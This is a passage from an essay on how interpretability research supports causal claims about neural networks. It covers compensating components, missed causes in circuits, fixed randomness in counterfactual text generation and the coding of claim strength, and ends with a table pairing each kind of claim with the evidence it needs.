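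If changing a component and rerunning the model has no effect on the output, the component may still have played a part, although *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes such a component as off the causal path. In the XOR network, H₁ and H₃ can each compensate for a change to the other. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts a definition by Joseph Halpern in which a cause is a minimal set of variables whose change would have prevented the outcome. H₁ and H₃ meet this definition as a pair, but a researcher has to think of testing them together.

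Showing that A affects B and that B affects C does not always show that A affects C. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells an example from philosophy in which a hiker sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. Survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Methods that keep only components with a large effect on the final output can therefore leave out earlier steps. In Pythia-70M, a circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for "the next item" with nothing leading to it. Mueller searched for what drives that feature and found earlier features for particular numbers and for increasing sequences.

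Chatbots usually choose each word at random according to the network's probabilities, and this random draw is a second outside factor. If a researcher edits the model and lets it write again with fresh randomness, the new text shows what the edited model might write, but not what it would have written on that occasion. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) therefore hold the randomness fixed. With it fixed, they found that edits aimed at gender had also changed unrelated completions.

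If nobody recorded the randomness, the probabilities alone are not enough to answer the question. Suppose a model continues "The soup was" with one of three words, and an edit changes their probabilities.

| | good | cold | bland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| After the edit | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The program draws a number between 0 and 1 and gives each word a stretch of that range as long as its probability. If the order is good, cold, bland, then "bland" covers 0.75 to 1 both before and after the edit, so a model that wrote "bland" would still have written it. If the order is good, bland, cold, then "bland" covers 0.5 to 0.75 before the edit and "cold" covers that whole stretch afterwards, so the model would have written "cold" instead. Programs that use these two orders always give the same probabilities, so no experiment that draws new random numbers can distinguish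 them. Developers who know the program and store its random numbers can replay them, as *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does to produce alternative versions of students' writing.

Rerunning a model with altered activations shows what the model would have done if those activations had been different, but it doesn't show what process generated the data. Whether it also shows what would have happened "if the model had been less honest" depends on what those activations represent.

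This dispute affects the pilot study's count because most of the one-rung gaps came from papers that described interventions such as patching in third-rung words. If a coder accepts a paper's comparison of individual runs as third-rung evidence, the gap disappears, but the paper is no closer to showing that its circuit is unique. Joshi and colleagues recognise elsewhere that ruling out alternative circuits is separate from reaching the right rung, but their coding puts both on one scale.

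### The defence from convention

Interpretability researchers could reply that these verbs are shorthand. Specialists may read "encodes" as "is decodable from" and "the circuit" as "the circuit we found". Joshi and colleagues accept that researchers often mean no more than this, and take the similar rates inside and outside abstracts as a sign of a shared habit.

This is a good defence against a charge of exaggeration, but a weaker reason to keep using the verbs, because the convention isn't settled. Joshi and colleagues put "encodes" on the third rung in their coding rules but on the first in their checklist for other researchers. If a paper uses a probe to claim that a model "encodes" tense, the claim is two rungs above the evidence under the rules and level with it under the checklist. They also move interchange interventions from the second rung to the third. Other readers have little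 chance of guessing which meaning a researcher intended if specialists can differ this much within one paper on wording.

More exact wording takes little effort. Joshi and colleagues praise the paper on Gemini's probes for writing that probes "may be promising" and for reporting where they failed. A careful sentence also names the inputs and the interventions, since changing either changes the claim. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives the example of swapping each variable of an explanation with probability 0.1 or 0.5. Swapping with probability 0.5 is a much harsher test, so a score from one test does not support a claim about the other.

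The sentences below are invented reports about the restaurant classifier.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A fair sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable | A probe that succeeds on new inputs and does clearly better than on random labels | "A linear probe detects complaints about service in new reviews with 92% accuracy." |
| The model uses it on these inputs | Interventions on stated inputs, compared with control edits | "Patching in the service representation from a friendlier review raised the predicted rating by 0.6 stars on average over 500 reviews." |
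| This output depended on it | A rerun on the same input, with any randomness held fixed and the replacement value stated | "With the service representation at its average value, the classifier would have given this review four stars instead of two." |
| It is the only mechanism | Tests of necessity, including joint ablations, and a search of every rival in a stated class | "Of all circuits with up to three attention heads, only this one reproduced the ratings." |
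| It matches a generating variable | A record of the generator's variables, experiments on the process that produced the data, or assumptions that make the variable identifiable | "The probe's readings match the service scores that our program used to write the reviews." |
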